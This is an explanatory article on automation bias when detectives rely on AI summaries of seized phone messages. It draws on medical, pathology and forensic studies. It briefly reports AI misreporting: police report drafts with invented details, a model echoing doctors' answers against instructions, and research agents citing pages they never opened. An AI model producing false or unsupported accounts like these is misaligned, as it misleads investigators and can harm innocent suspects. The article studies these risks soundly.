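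Adams and colleagues also found that the AI-assisted reports used more complex language and were harder to read, but the supervisors' ratings did not reflect this. On Just Science, Adams said he had never seen an officer get into trouble over a misspelled word in cross-examination, whereas wrong or missing facts often cause trouble. Fluent writing could make a weak report look thorough, though the reviewers' lower accuracy ratings suggest it did not entirely do so here.

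Users' own impressions are not a reliable guide to how well these tools work. *No Man's Hand* (2024), an earlier report by Adams and colleagues on a randomized trial of Draft One, found that the tool did not help officers write reports faster. But according to Adams, about half of the officers who had used it said it saved them time. The finding on speed doesn't carry over directly to summaries of evidence, since reading a summary of 200,000 messages must take less time than reading them all. But detectives' testimonials that a tool is accurate or thorough are harder to rely on when officers misjudged how long their own work took.

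### False details and the memory of the person who reads them

Plausible errors in machine-written reports are harder to spot than obvious ones. In Heber City, Utah, an AI-generated draft made an obvious error when it stated that an officer had "shape-shifted into a frog", as Law Officer's *Did A Police Officer Turn Into A Frog?* (2026) describes. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, told police in the Seattle area not to draft reports with AI. Route Fifty's *Slow approach to law enforcement AI could combat errors and bias* (2025) quotes one of their examples, an "otherwise excellent report" that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene.

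An officer who attended that incident could have noticed the mistake from memory, but a supervisor who was elsewhere probably could not. A detective reading a machine summary of a phone's contents is in the supervisor's position. She did not take part in the conversations, so she has no memory of them that would contradict a plausible false sentence.

It is hard to find out how often officers correct such mistakes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found that officers using Draft One copy its text into a report and that the draft disappears when they close the window. Nobody can compare the two versions to see what the officer changed.

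People who first learn the facts correctly may still misremember them after reading an inaccurate AI-generated report. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) gave 432 participants an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later, the participants read an AI-generated report of the same incident, which was either accurate or contained misinformation. They then took memory tests and rated their perceptions of what had happened. The misinformation significantly impaired their memory and influenced how they saw the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

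This is an example of the misinformation effect, in which inaccurate information received after an event changes people's memory of it. *Should AI be helping police with their inquiries?* (May and Milne, 2026) calls it one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology. AI therefore doesn't have to be unusually persuasive to cause the problem, and a false report written by a person might well have had much the same effect. The finding about people who identify with the police is more troubling, because detectives probably identify with the police more than most members of the public do.

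Spearing and colleagues tested two safeguards by having some participants actively look for errors in the report and others watch body camera footage of the incident. They call these safeguards "largely effective" in their journal abstract but claim only "partial protection" in their conference abstract. Either description is more encouraging than Skitka's results from ordering and prompting people to verify.

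Looking for errors may have worked because the participants had read an accurate account the day before and could compare the report with what they remembered. A detective who starts with the machine summary has nothing to compare it with, and if she ever sees the true version, the false one may already have shaped her judgment. Watching the footage is closer to opening the original messages, and it suggests that going back to the raw material can undo some of a false report's influence. But a recording of one incident is far quicker to review than the contents of a phone. The experiment also concerned false information, so it doesn't show that either safeguard would reveal something the report left out.

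Adams and Quinn both worry that officers remember less when they review a machine's text than when they write their own. Adams told Just Science that writing is a way of thinking, and that a sergeant asked about an incident a year later would remember a report she wrote better than one she had only read. Quinn added that writing up an investigation makes an officer ask how she knows each fact, and whether it came from a search or from a single informant with an agenda. A detective who receives a finished summary can skip that step, and a rumour from one chat may then seem as reliable as a bank transfer.

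Adams suggests that officers write an outline or notes, have the model turn these into prose, and then edit every sentence themselves. For phone evidence, a detective would have to read at least some of the messages to write useful notes, which would also give her something to compare the summary with. Adams did not cite a trial of this approach, and it would take up some of the time the software is supposed to save.

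May and Milne add that nobody yet knows whether errors compound as information passes through several stages that each involve AI. A police tool might transcribe a voice message, summarize the chat that contains it, and build a case narrative from the summary. A detective who checked the narrative against the summary would find that they agreed, even if the transcript was wrong.

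## Doctors shown wrong machine advice

Unlike the Dutch police scenarios, a medical case can have a known diagnosis, so researchers can give doctors wrong advice and count how many accept it. In some of these experiments, a language model supplies the advice.

### A trial of doctors trained to question AI

The most direct evidence on training comes from *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial published in *NEJM AI* (2026). The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour AI course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside their usual reference sources.

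Half of the doctors got error-free recommendations for all six patients. For the other half, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three patients. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

Doctors with error-free recommendations scored 84.9 percent on average, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The top diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases in the first group and 76.1 percent in the second. Half of the second group's recommendations were sound, so the loss in the other cases was probably about twice the average, or 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70 percent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT,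 so the doctors who read the wrong advice may have lost even more.

A 20-hour course did not stop doctors from accepting bad advice, and most detectives will probably get less training than that before they use a summarizing tool. But every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show how untrained doctors would have done. Skitka's students made fewer commission errors after learning about them by name, so training may well help somewhat, but a police force shouldn't treat it as sufficient protection.

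The trial also had no group that worked without ChatGPT. Good recommendations may have raised the first group's scores above what doctors achieve alone, in which case part of the gap between the groups reflects that help rather than harm from bad advice. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared misleading and correct AI explanations with no explanation in a trial of 111 medical students. The misleading explanations significantly reduced diagnostic accuracy, so wrong advice does harm, at least for beginners. The correct ones brought no significant improvement.

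A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy applied at the moment of decision. In it, 72 doctors with AI training received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The researchers derived these ratings from three language models of different families. The doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

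A police tool could use other models to rate each sentence of a summary in the same way. Models can often recognise a bad diagnosis from general medical knowledge, but to identify Adam's "package" as a pram, they would need the thread in which his sister explained it. If they were all given the same preselected messages without that thread, they could all rate the false sentence as correct.

### Pathologists who abandoned a correct estimate

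Researchers can tell whether advice made people abandon a correct answer only if they know what those people answered without it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images without AI. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task on the same images with an AI's predictions on the screen. It was a working AI that was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

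In a negative consultation, someone with the right answer changes to a wrong one after receiving wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 percent, the tumour content needed for a common method of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, the experts moved to the AI's side of that threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases, and the other 38 were negative consultations.

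Negative consultations made up about 7 percent of the 560 aided estimates, in line with the 6 to 11 percent in earlier medical research. But in many of the 560, a negative consultation was impossible because the expert's first estimate was already wrong or the AI was right. The rate must be higher among experts who were right at first and then received wrong advice. If 200 of the estimates had met those conditions, for example, the rate would be 19 percent.

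The AI nevertheless made the experts' estimates more accurate on average. This is possible because an estimate can move closer to the true figure and still cross to the wrong side of the 25 percent line, as when the true figure is 24 percent and an expert goes from 10 to 27. Most negative consultations were not near misses like this, since the final estimates in those 38 cases were off by about 24 points on average.

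### Overturning a judgment and bending one

A detective who begins with the machine summary has no earlier judgment to overturn. A count of negative consultations would therefore show no errors for her, even if she believed every false sentence in the summary. The count also leaves out an estimate that bad advice moves from 5 to 24 percent, although it would include a move from 24 to 26 percent.

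Errors that the person and the machine share can go undetected. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Rosbach's group in which an AI prediction matched a pathologist's mistaken estimate and reinforced it, an effect called false confirmation. A detective who suspects the wrong person would be in the same position if the machine's summary agreed with her.

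Anchoring therefore needs a measure of how far advice pulls a judgment, whether or not the judgment ends up wrong. The usual one is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first says 20 percent, sees a prediction of 40 and settles on 30 has given the prediction a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, and 1 means the person adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues estimated similar weights with a regression, a statistical model that predicted each expert's aided estimate from their unaided one and the AI's prediction. Overall, the expert's own estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction 0.44.

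| | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.55 | 15.29 |
| Average error with AI | 11.74 | 12.23 |
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those consultations | 19.42 | 27.79 |
| Weight of the expert's unaided estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight of the AI's prediction | 0.41 | 0.48 |

Under time pressure, negative consultations were no more frequent, but the errors in them were larger and experts gave the AI's prediction more weight. With only 19 cases in each group, the difference in error size is uncertain. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, with scores on a reliance scale from 0 to 1 falling by 0.06 for each step up through four bands of experience. Experts who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more.

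Rosbach and colleagues note that giving advice a weight near one half can be sensible when the advice is well-meant and independent, though people usually move only about 30 percent of the way toward it. It becomes a bias when people can't stop giving weight to bad advice. In this study, the AI's influence weakened when it was less accurate but did not disappear.

The weight of 0.44 is probably too high, however. Experts judging the same image twice would not give exactly the same answer, and no group repeated the task without the AI to show how much answers change on their own. A good expert and a good AI both respond to the cells in the image, so the AI's prediction would partly predict an expert's second estimate even if the expert had never seen that prediction. Some of the 38 negative consultations may also be changes that the experts would have made without the AI.

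A cleaner test of anchoring randomly assigns some people to see the advice first and others to judge first.

### Deciding before the advice arrives

In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, researchers asked physicians to think aloud while they made diagnoses. Some saw AI advice together with the patient's information, some saw it only after an initial diagnosis, and some got no advice. Those who made a diagnosis before seeing the advice were the most accurate, and those without advice were the least accurate. The physicians who diagnosed first also processed the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling correct advice from incorrect. They gained more from good advice that contradicted them, as a detective with the wrong suspect would need to.

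Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, found no advantage in having doctors answer before they saw the AI's analysis. They gave 70 US doctors up to six vignettes and a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its analysis with the doctor's. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 percent. Those who answered first scored 75 percent, then 82 percent after seeing the analysis and revising their answers. The three-point difference between the groups' final scores was not significant, but the trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026).

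The quality of the advice may explain the disagreement. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and the AI working alone scored higher than either group of doctors. If the advice is usually better than the person's own answer, anything that makes people defer to it will raise their scores. The trial shows that letting a good AI go first can be harmless or helpful, but it is weak evidence that doing so is safe when the AI is wrong.

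It also found a problem with the opposite order. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the vignette, and the AI's supposedly independent analysis moved towards them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's output contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the doctor went first and 3 percent when the AI did. The researchers had instructed the model to disregard the doctor's answers. A detective who writes down her theory before opening a summary should therefore keep it out of the software, or the summary may repeat it.

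Deciding first seems to make people more resistant to good advice as well as bad. In *Who Goes First?*, 19 veterinary radiologists looked for abnormalities in X-rays. Those who had to record provisional answers first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. That would be a serious drawback in an investigation, where a colleague may be the only person who can point out a missed message.

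But people who have recorded an answer may still change it. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues had 81 laypeople choose a diagnosis for written symptoms and then listen to a scripted AI recommendation. Participants changed their answer in 45.7 percent of trials when the AI disagreed with them, compared with 1.2 percent when it agreed. The researchers scored no answer as correct, so these changes can't be counted as improvements or mistakes. People without medical knowledge also had little reason to stick to their answers, and a detective who has spent two weeks on a suspect may be much less willing to switch.

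Face matching is the closest of these tasks to police work. In *AI-augmented decision-making in one-to-one face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and Gaube tested a design in which people first decided whether two faces matched and received the AI's advice only if it conflicted with their decision. People using this design outperformed the AI alone. Letting people request advice whenever they wanted did not significantly change their overall performance.

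Showing a detective only the advice that conflicts with her theory would prevent an agreeing summary from giving her false confidence, at least until she learned that no advice meant agreement. But this would be hard to do with a summary of a whole phone, because, unlike a face match, a theory can be partly right. She might be right about a meeting but wrong about its purpose.

### Forcing people to think, and what it costs

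Asking people to decide first is one kind of cognitive forcing function, a step built into a task to interrupt quick, intuitive answers and make people reason. Hospitals use others, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing functions on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI, which was sometimes wrong, suggested replacements and explained them.

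One group had to click a button to see the machine's suggestion, another had to make their own choice before seeing it, and a third had to wait 30 seconds. These designs reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing the suggestion and explanation immediately, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than those who don't, so the officers who most need these designs may benefit least from them.

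Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would be violent. Predicting violence resembles a police decision more than choosing ingredients does, because it requires judging a person from incomplete information. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also warns that too much interruption can increase mental load and worsen performance.

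Forcing steps can also make people reject good advice, as *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes of the meal experiment. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 claims about a phone, of which 100 are false. A forcing step leads a detective to reject 30 false claims that she would otherwise have accepted, but also 45 (5 percent) of the 900 true ones, so she makes 15 more mistakes than before. This could still be worthwhile if the false claims would have incriminated someone and the true ones were minor. But if one of the 45 true claims gave a suspect an alibi, rejecting it would harm the person the forcing step was meant to protect.

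Deciding before the AI did took doctors only a little longer in the vignettes. Everett and colleagues' doctors averaged 688 seconds per case when they decided first and 631 when the AI did, a difference that was not significant. After the researchers excluded six participants who had not fully followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds, which was significant. All six were among the 43 who had to decide first, although a member of the research team was on hand to help. Detectives in a busy police station would probably follow such instructions less closely.

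Some experts may also resent receiving advice only after they have made a decision. *The Devil's Advocate*, which draws on an experiment with 30 rehabilitation physicians, argues that this order makes contradictions more obvious and can threaten senior experts' sense of authority. A chief inspector may feel the same way if she has already told her team whom she suspects. Writing down the first judgment privately, before any discussion, might reduce that pressure.

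### Detectives take weeks and change the evidence

In these experiments, people could form an opinion without the machine in a few seconds to about ten minutes. A detective can't do that with 200,000 messages. Before seeing the summary, she could form an opinion on only part of the phone's contents, such as the threads from the day of the crime, and someone would have to choose that part without relying on the summary. Forensic laboratories have review procedures based on the same idea, but usually apply them to much smaller pieces of evidence.

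The vignettes also gave doctors the relevant facts, so a careful reader had a chance of catching the wrong advice. The planted errors therefore tested for commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) provides the closest evidence on preselection. In that study, an AI only listed treatment plans as options. Clinicians chose a listed plan 38.5 percent of the time, compared with 15.6 percent for clinicians without the AI. Even when the listed plans were poor, the share choosing one rose from 1.8 to 17.8 percent. Police tools that suggest leads could steer an investigation in the same way without making any false statements.

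Detectives rarely work against a ten-second countdown, and a longer investigation should give them more chances to correct a mistake. But a detective's belief can produce new evidence, like Adam's confused answers about the package, while a pathologist's belief doesn't change the tissue sample. Adam's interview stays in the file even if the summary is corrected a month later. Counting how many detectives changed a correct judgment would not measure this damage.

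Researchers could measure whether an error in a summary spreads by giving some detectives a false summary and others a correct one, then having all of them interview an actor with a fixed account of his movements. Other officers, who had seen neither summary, would read the transcripts and rate his guilt. If they rated him guiltier when the interviewer had read the false summary, the error would have spread to people who never read that summary.

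The experiments probably made people more suspicious than they would be at work. In both trials with planted errors, half of the recommendations shown to the error group were wrong, so a doctor who caught one had good reason to distrust the rest. A detective using a police tool that made a serious error in one summary out of fifty would have much less reason to distrust it.

The protective effect of experience is the finding least likely to apply to detectives. A doctor sometimes learns from a later test, or from the patient's recovery, that a diagnosis was wrong. But a detective whose mistaken theory leads to a conviction usually has no reason to doubt it, and may trust both her own judgment and machine summaries more in the next case.

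## Whether people open the sources behind a summary

The makers of police software, and many officers who use it, respond to worries about errors by saying that the detective goes back to the source. Nobody seems to have published a study of how often detectives do this. But researchers have logged how often web users, students and scientists do, and a German group has measured how much of the evidence people looked at before they accepted a machine's diagnosis.

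### How often people click on a citation

In 2024 Google began putting AI-written summaries, with links to their sources, at the top of many search pages. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the March 2025 browsing of 900 US adults. Of their 68,879 searches, 12,593 produced a summary.

| What people did next | Page with a summary | Page without one |
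|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source in the summary | 1% | n/a |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The 1 percent figure may be slightly too low, because the researchers collected only the first three sources in each summary. They also reran the searches in April, so some people may have seen a different page in March. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) gives the same figure, but it also used a month of browsing by 900 people in the United States, so it probably draws on the same data and isn't independent confirmation.

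Most of these people had little reason to check anything. The typical summary was 67 words long, and long searches and searches phrased as questions were the most likely to produce one. A short answer may be enough for many of those searches, which could explain part of the gap between 8 and 15 percent.

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The researchers did not mention the references, but the task gave the students a reason to check them. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but the students hovered over only about 22 percent of them and clicked on about 12 percent. Their satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5, even with systems whose references were poor. The study is very small, and one of the questions was why leaves change colour,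 which the students may have felt they already knew.

Scientists are a closer match for detectives, since they have to defend what they write. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, analysed about 259,000 queries to two research tools from the Allen Institute for AI. One tool writes a report in which each citation opens a card with a supporting excerpt. Users clicked on this evidence 27 percent more often at their fourth query than at their first. That is encouraging, but the increase is relative, so it would raise a rate of 10 percent only to about 13. People who make a fourth query may also be more diligent than those who don't.

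The other tool lists papers with a short explanation of why each is relevant. Clicks through to the papers fell by 24 percent over the same period, and Haddad and colleagues think the list gave experienced users enough context. A detective could likewise decide that an excerpt printed beside a sentence gives enough context. In Adam's case, an excerpt about the "package" would have seemed to confirm the summary, because the explanation was in a different thread.

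People also leave sources unopened when no AI is involved. In *When patrons "click" with the library's literature searches*, patrons opened about 10 percent of the links to scholarly work in searches that librarians had done for them, but 38 percent of the links to UpToDate, a quick clinical reference. This suggests that detectives would check more sources if each link in police software opened the exact message with the conversation around it.

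People with a professional duty to check sources don't always do it. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a public database that by November 2026 listed 2,292 court cases with AI-fabricated or suspect content. In one of them, a US federal court sanctioned three attorneys after eight of the nine citations from their firm's AI tool proved fictitious. Those attorneys knew that a judge and an opponent would read what they filed. We can't tell from the database how many lawyers do check, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without a problem. In September 2026 a US appeals court, the Tenth Circuit, proposed requiring a human to verify the citations and quotations in any filing prepared with generative AI. Such a rule may not be enough, since telling students to verify made no significant difference in Skitka's experiment.

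### Looking at the evidence without taking it in

Opening a source is only the start of checking it. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026), an article on health misinformation, separates three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for what the reader wants to do. A working link shows that the source exists, but somebody has to read the source and think about it to answer the other two questions.

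Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology studied whether people check an automated diagnosis, using a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm and offered a diagnosis. The operator could verify it by clicking on gauges and graphs, each of which then stayed visible for ten seconds. The researchers had worked out in advance which readings a proper check required, so they could compare these with the ones each person opened. They had trained the participants, who were engineering students, for hours and explicitly warned them that the aid might fail, and at some point it gave a wrong diagnosis.

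*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports one such experiment, and *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two more.

| Experiment | Readings opened while the aid was right | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Of these, had opened everything needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues, 23 students | 60% | 74% | 20% |
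| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment, 42 students with an aid | 93.5% | 18 (43%) | 11 of 18 |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment, 88 students | 92% or 97%, depending on the group | 11 (12.5%) | 5 of 11 |

The 60 percent figure covers every relevant reading, while the later figures cover only the strictly necessary ones, so comparing them overstates how much more careful the students in 2012 were. In the first 2012 experiment, 13 of 14 other students who worked without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the fault was not especially hard. The aid's advice is the most likely reason that so many others got it wrong.

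Most of the students who missed the aid's error in that experiment had opened every reading they needed. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading once the numbers stopped fitting the diagnosis, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. In the second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation straight after the decision and asked people what they had seen. Of the five who had opened everything and still followed the wrong advice, four could not report the readings correctly. Three of those four said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much lower than normal. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". The group is very small, but the pattern fits the timing data from the first experiment.

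If detectives do the same, a log of opened citations will overstate how much they checked. The time spent on each message would be a better measure, though still a rough one. Messages are also often more ambiguous than these gauges, which directly contradicted the wrong diagnosis. But the students were handling two other tasks while the fault got worse, whereas a detective can reread a thread.

### What it costs to check

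In the first 2012 experiment, students completed about 98 percent of the necessary steps when a check took two readings, and about 91 percent when they also had to intervene in the system. A few extra clicks made the checks less thorough, and the differences in effort are far larger on a phone.

In the invented example of the phone with 200,000 messages, the detective's search returned 57. If the summary cites all 57 and she spends two minutes on each, she needs 114 minutes. Two minutes is probably a reasonable guess. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) estimates that tracing one ambiguous medical reference takes two to five minutes. A direct link removes the tracing, but she still has to read the conversation around the message. Even at five minutes each, she would finish in under five hours.

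Reading every message on the phone at five seconds each would take her about 278 hours, or seven working weeks. That is almost 150 times as long as checking the citations at two minutes each.

However, checking citations can reveal only false sentences, not omissions. An omitted message could be anywhere among the other 199,943, so she would have to read nearly all of them to be sure that the software left out nothing important. Even if she knew that exactly one crucial message was missing, she would on average read half the messages, which would take about 139 hours, before she found it.

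She can do better than that by starting with the most promising threads. If she reads everything from the evening of the crime, she will soon find the suspect telling his mother that his bus has broken down. She would have no such reason to open a sister's messages about a pram. She could even open all 57 citations, find every sentence accurate, and become more confident in a summary that leaves out both the bus and the pram.

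She also can't assume that the software has processed the messages before and after the ones it cites. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) logged the activity of AI agents that write reports from web searches. Two of OpenAI's models opened between 9 and 30 percent of the pages they cited, depending on the model and the test, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5 opened less than 4 percent. The agents relied mostly on what appeared in the search results. Police tools search a case file instead of the web, so their rates may be quite different, but a model that receives only selected passages similarly lacks the text around them.

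Sellers' promises about time make sense only if detectives do no more than check citations. According to The Record, Tranquility AI claims on its website that TimePilot can clear 50 backlogged cases a year and save 14,520 hours, or about 290 hours a case. Two hours of checking citations would take up little of that time, but a full search for omissions on our phone would take up nearly all of it. Ian Adams's view that the promised savings never fully materialize therefore seems right if due diligence includes looking for what the tool missed, but too pessimistic if it only means checking what the tool wrote.

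### Why more accurate summaries may get less checking

If one sentence in ten of a summary is false, a detective who spends two minutes checking each sentence against its source will find an error about every 20 minutes, which gives her good reason to keep checking. If one in 200 is false, she will find an error about every six hours and 40 minutes. After a few weeks of finding nothing she may well stop, and on most days she will lose nothing by stopping.

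The number of false sentences that survive depends on how many there are and what share of them a detective leaves unchecked. If a summary of 100 sentences has ten false ones and she checks 80 percent of the sentences, two get through on average. If a better model makes only four false ones but she now checks 20 percent, 3.2 get through, which is worse. If the model makes one error in 200 sentences and she checks nothing, an average of half an error per 100 sentences gets through. I made up these checking rates, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Moderate improvements in accuracy can let more errors through if people check less, while very large ones help even if people stop checking. This applies only to false sentences, and a model can write more accurate sentences without getting better at finding the message about the bus.

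*Automated decision aids*, an experiment on air traffic control, supports the first step of the argument. An aid that was right 95 percent of the time influenced people's choices more than one that was right 75 percent of the time, and people trusted it more. When the advice was wrong, they made more errors than they did with no aid.

Rare faults are especially easy to miss the first time. Bahner and colleagues set up their aid to report nine faults correctly and then fail to report the tenth. Half of the students had experienced two such failures in training, and 18 percent of them overlooked the tenth fault. The others had only been warned that this could happen, and 80 percent of them overlooked it. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the two groups did about equally well (18 and 22 percent overlooked it). These results are much better than anything Skitka's remedies achieved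 against omission errors, although each group had only about a dozen students.

Having seen the aid fail also made people less likely to follow wrong advice. In the second 2012 experiment, about 20 percent of those meeting their first wrong diagnosis followed it, compared with 4.5 percent of those who had already seen the aid fail once. Their trust recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* had concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. In this experiment, exposure to real failures did not prevent the bias either, but reduced it considerably.

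One result counts against the idea that people steadily become less vigilant as an aid keeps being right. Among students who had not seen the aid fail before, 27 percent followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and only 14 percent did so after 20. The difference was not statistically significant, but a steady decline in vigilance would have produced the opposite pattern. A couple of hours in a laboratory may be too short to show the effect of six months of good summaries, or people may settle on a level of checking very early. Either way, the evidence that an aid's first failure misleads people is stronger than the evidence that their vigilance declines gradually.

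Police forces would have trouble relying on experience to keep detectives alert, because learning to spot one kind of error may not help with another. In one experiment, students who had learned to watch for faults the aid did not report still followed its wrong diagnosis just as often as the others. In an earlier experiment by the same group, students who had seen wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more thoroughly but were no more watchful when the aid was silent. A detective who catches a false sentence in a summary may therefore start opening more citations but still never look for messages the summary left out.

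The students also found out when the aid had missed something. The experimenter told them during training, and later the oxygen or pressure drifted out of range. Detectives get no such feedback when a summary leaves out an alibi. A force could provide it by training them on phones where the instructor knows which message the tool misses. These results suggest that the training should also include false sentences.

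### Full reading was never the alternative

Defenders of these tools can reply that no detective would spend seven weeks on one phone. Sheriff Dorsey told The Record that phones with a terabyte of data are not unusual. The realistic alternatives to the tools are keyword search and partial reading.

Keyword search can miss exonerating evidence in the same way. A detective who types in "gun" will not find the bus or the pram. She will also miss messages in which the suspect calls a gun something else, whereas Tranquility AI claims that TimePilot understands most slang and at least 120 languages. But keyword search returns the messages themselves, so it can't add a false sentence, and a bare list of hits looks less like finished work than a summary does.

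Pew Research Center's figures allow a rough comparison. People opened a source or an ordinary link from the results page in about 9 percent of visits with a summary and 15 percent of visits without one. Even without a summary, most people opened nothing, but a summary may well reduce the little reading that would otherwise happen.

Suppose the detective has one eight-hour day for the phone. Without the tool, she can read 5,760 messages at five seconds each, or 2.9 percent of the total. With it, she can check all 57 citations and still read about 4,400 other messages. She loses less than a quarter of her own reading but gains the tool's findings, which seems worthwhile.

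It depends on her doing that reading after she gets the summary. If she stops after checking the citations, she will learn only that the 57 messages are real, and 48 of them point to the suspect.

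## Blind and sequential review of seized messages

A police force could make sure that detectives read some of the seized messages themselves by having them do so before they see the summary. Some forensic laboratories already use sequential unmasking and blind review, but both methods need changes before they can be used on messages from a phone.

### The trace first, then the suspect

A fingerprint examiner often compares a smudged partial print from a crime scene with a clear one from a suspect. If she studies the clear print first, she knows which features to look for and may find them in the smudge. Dror illustrates the effect of order with a symbol that could be a B or a 13. People tend to see a B if they read from left to right, starting with an A, but often see a 13 if they read from right to left, starting with a 14.

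Bioforensics' *Sequential Unmasking* collects two letters that proposed a remedy, one from 2008 on DNA interpretation and one from 2015, by Dror and six colleagues, on forensic decisions more widely. The 2015 version is called Linear Sequential Unmasking (LSU). The examiner analyses the trace from the crime scene by itself and records her findings and her confidence in them before she sees any reference material, such as the suspect's print or DNA profile. She may then revise her analysis to correct real mistakes, but only within limits, because otherwise she could rewrite it to fit the suspect.

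LSU works only where there is something to compare. Dror and Kukucka (2021), in *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)*, extended it to expert decisions in general because people can reach different decisions when they see the same information in a different order. Under LSU-E, the examiner starts with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant, and documents how her assessment changes as more arrives. Biasing power is how strongly an item could sway the reading of everything after it, objectivity is how little it depends on somebody's interpretation, and relevance is how much it matters to the question. Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, quote two of Dror and Kukucka's examples: a video recording is typically more objective than an eyewitness account of the same event, and a sober witness's statement may come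 before an intoxicated one's.

LSU-E delays relevant information and excludes irrelevant information entirely. Laboratories often fail to exclude it. According to Dror, fingerprint examiners learn the suspect's criminal history in over 40 percent of cases, although it has no bearing on whether two prints match.

Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues designed a worksheet to help laboratories apply the method, and they think any forensic discipline could adopt it (*A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, 2022). In a phone review, call times and location records would probably come early, because they leave less room for interpretation than a joke between friends. A machine summary would come late because, although it may be highly relevant, a model has already selected and interpreted the messages, and the result reads like a conclusion.

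### The fingerprint on the bag of detonators

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police recovered a fingerprint from a plastic bag of detonators and sent it to the FBI, which searched its database for similar prints. On 19 March, the FBI's laboratory identified the print as that of Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) recounts that agents watched him around the clock, learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute, and arrested him on 6 May. On 19 May, Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud, and Mayfield went free the next day after two weeks in custody.

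The review listed six main causes. One was that the two men's prints were unusually similar, and another was that the laboratory did not re-examine the print after Spanish police reported a negative result on 13 April. A third was circular reasoning, in which Mayfield's known prints influenced how the examiners read the smudged one. Some of the features they had used to identify him did not exist in Daoud's prints.

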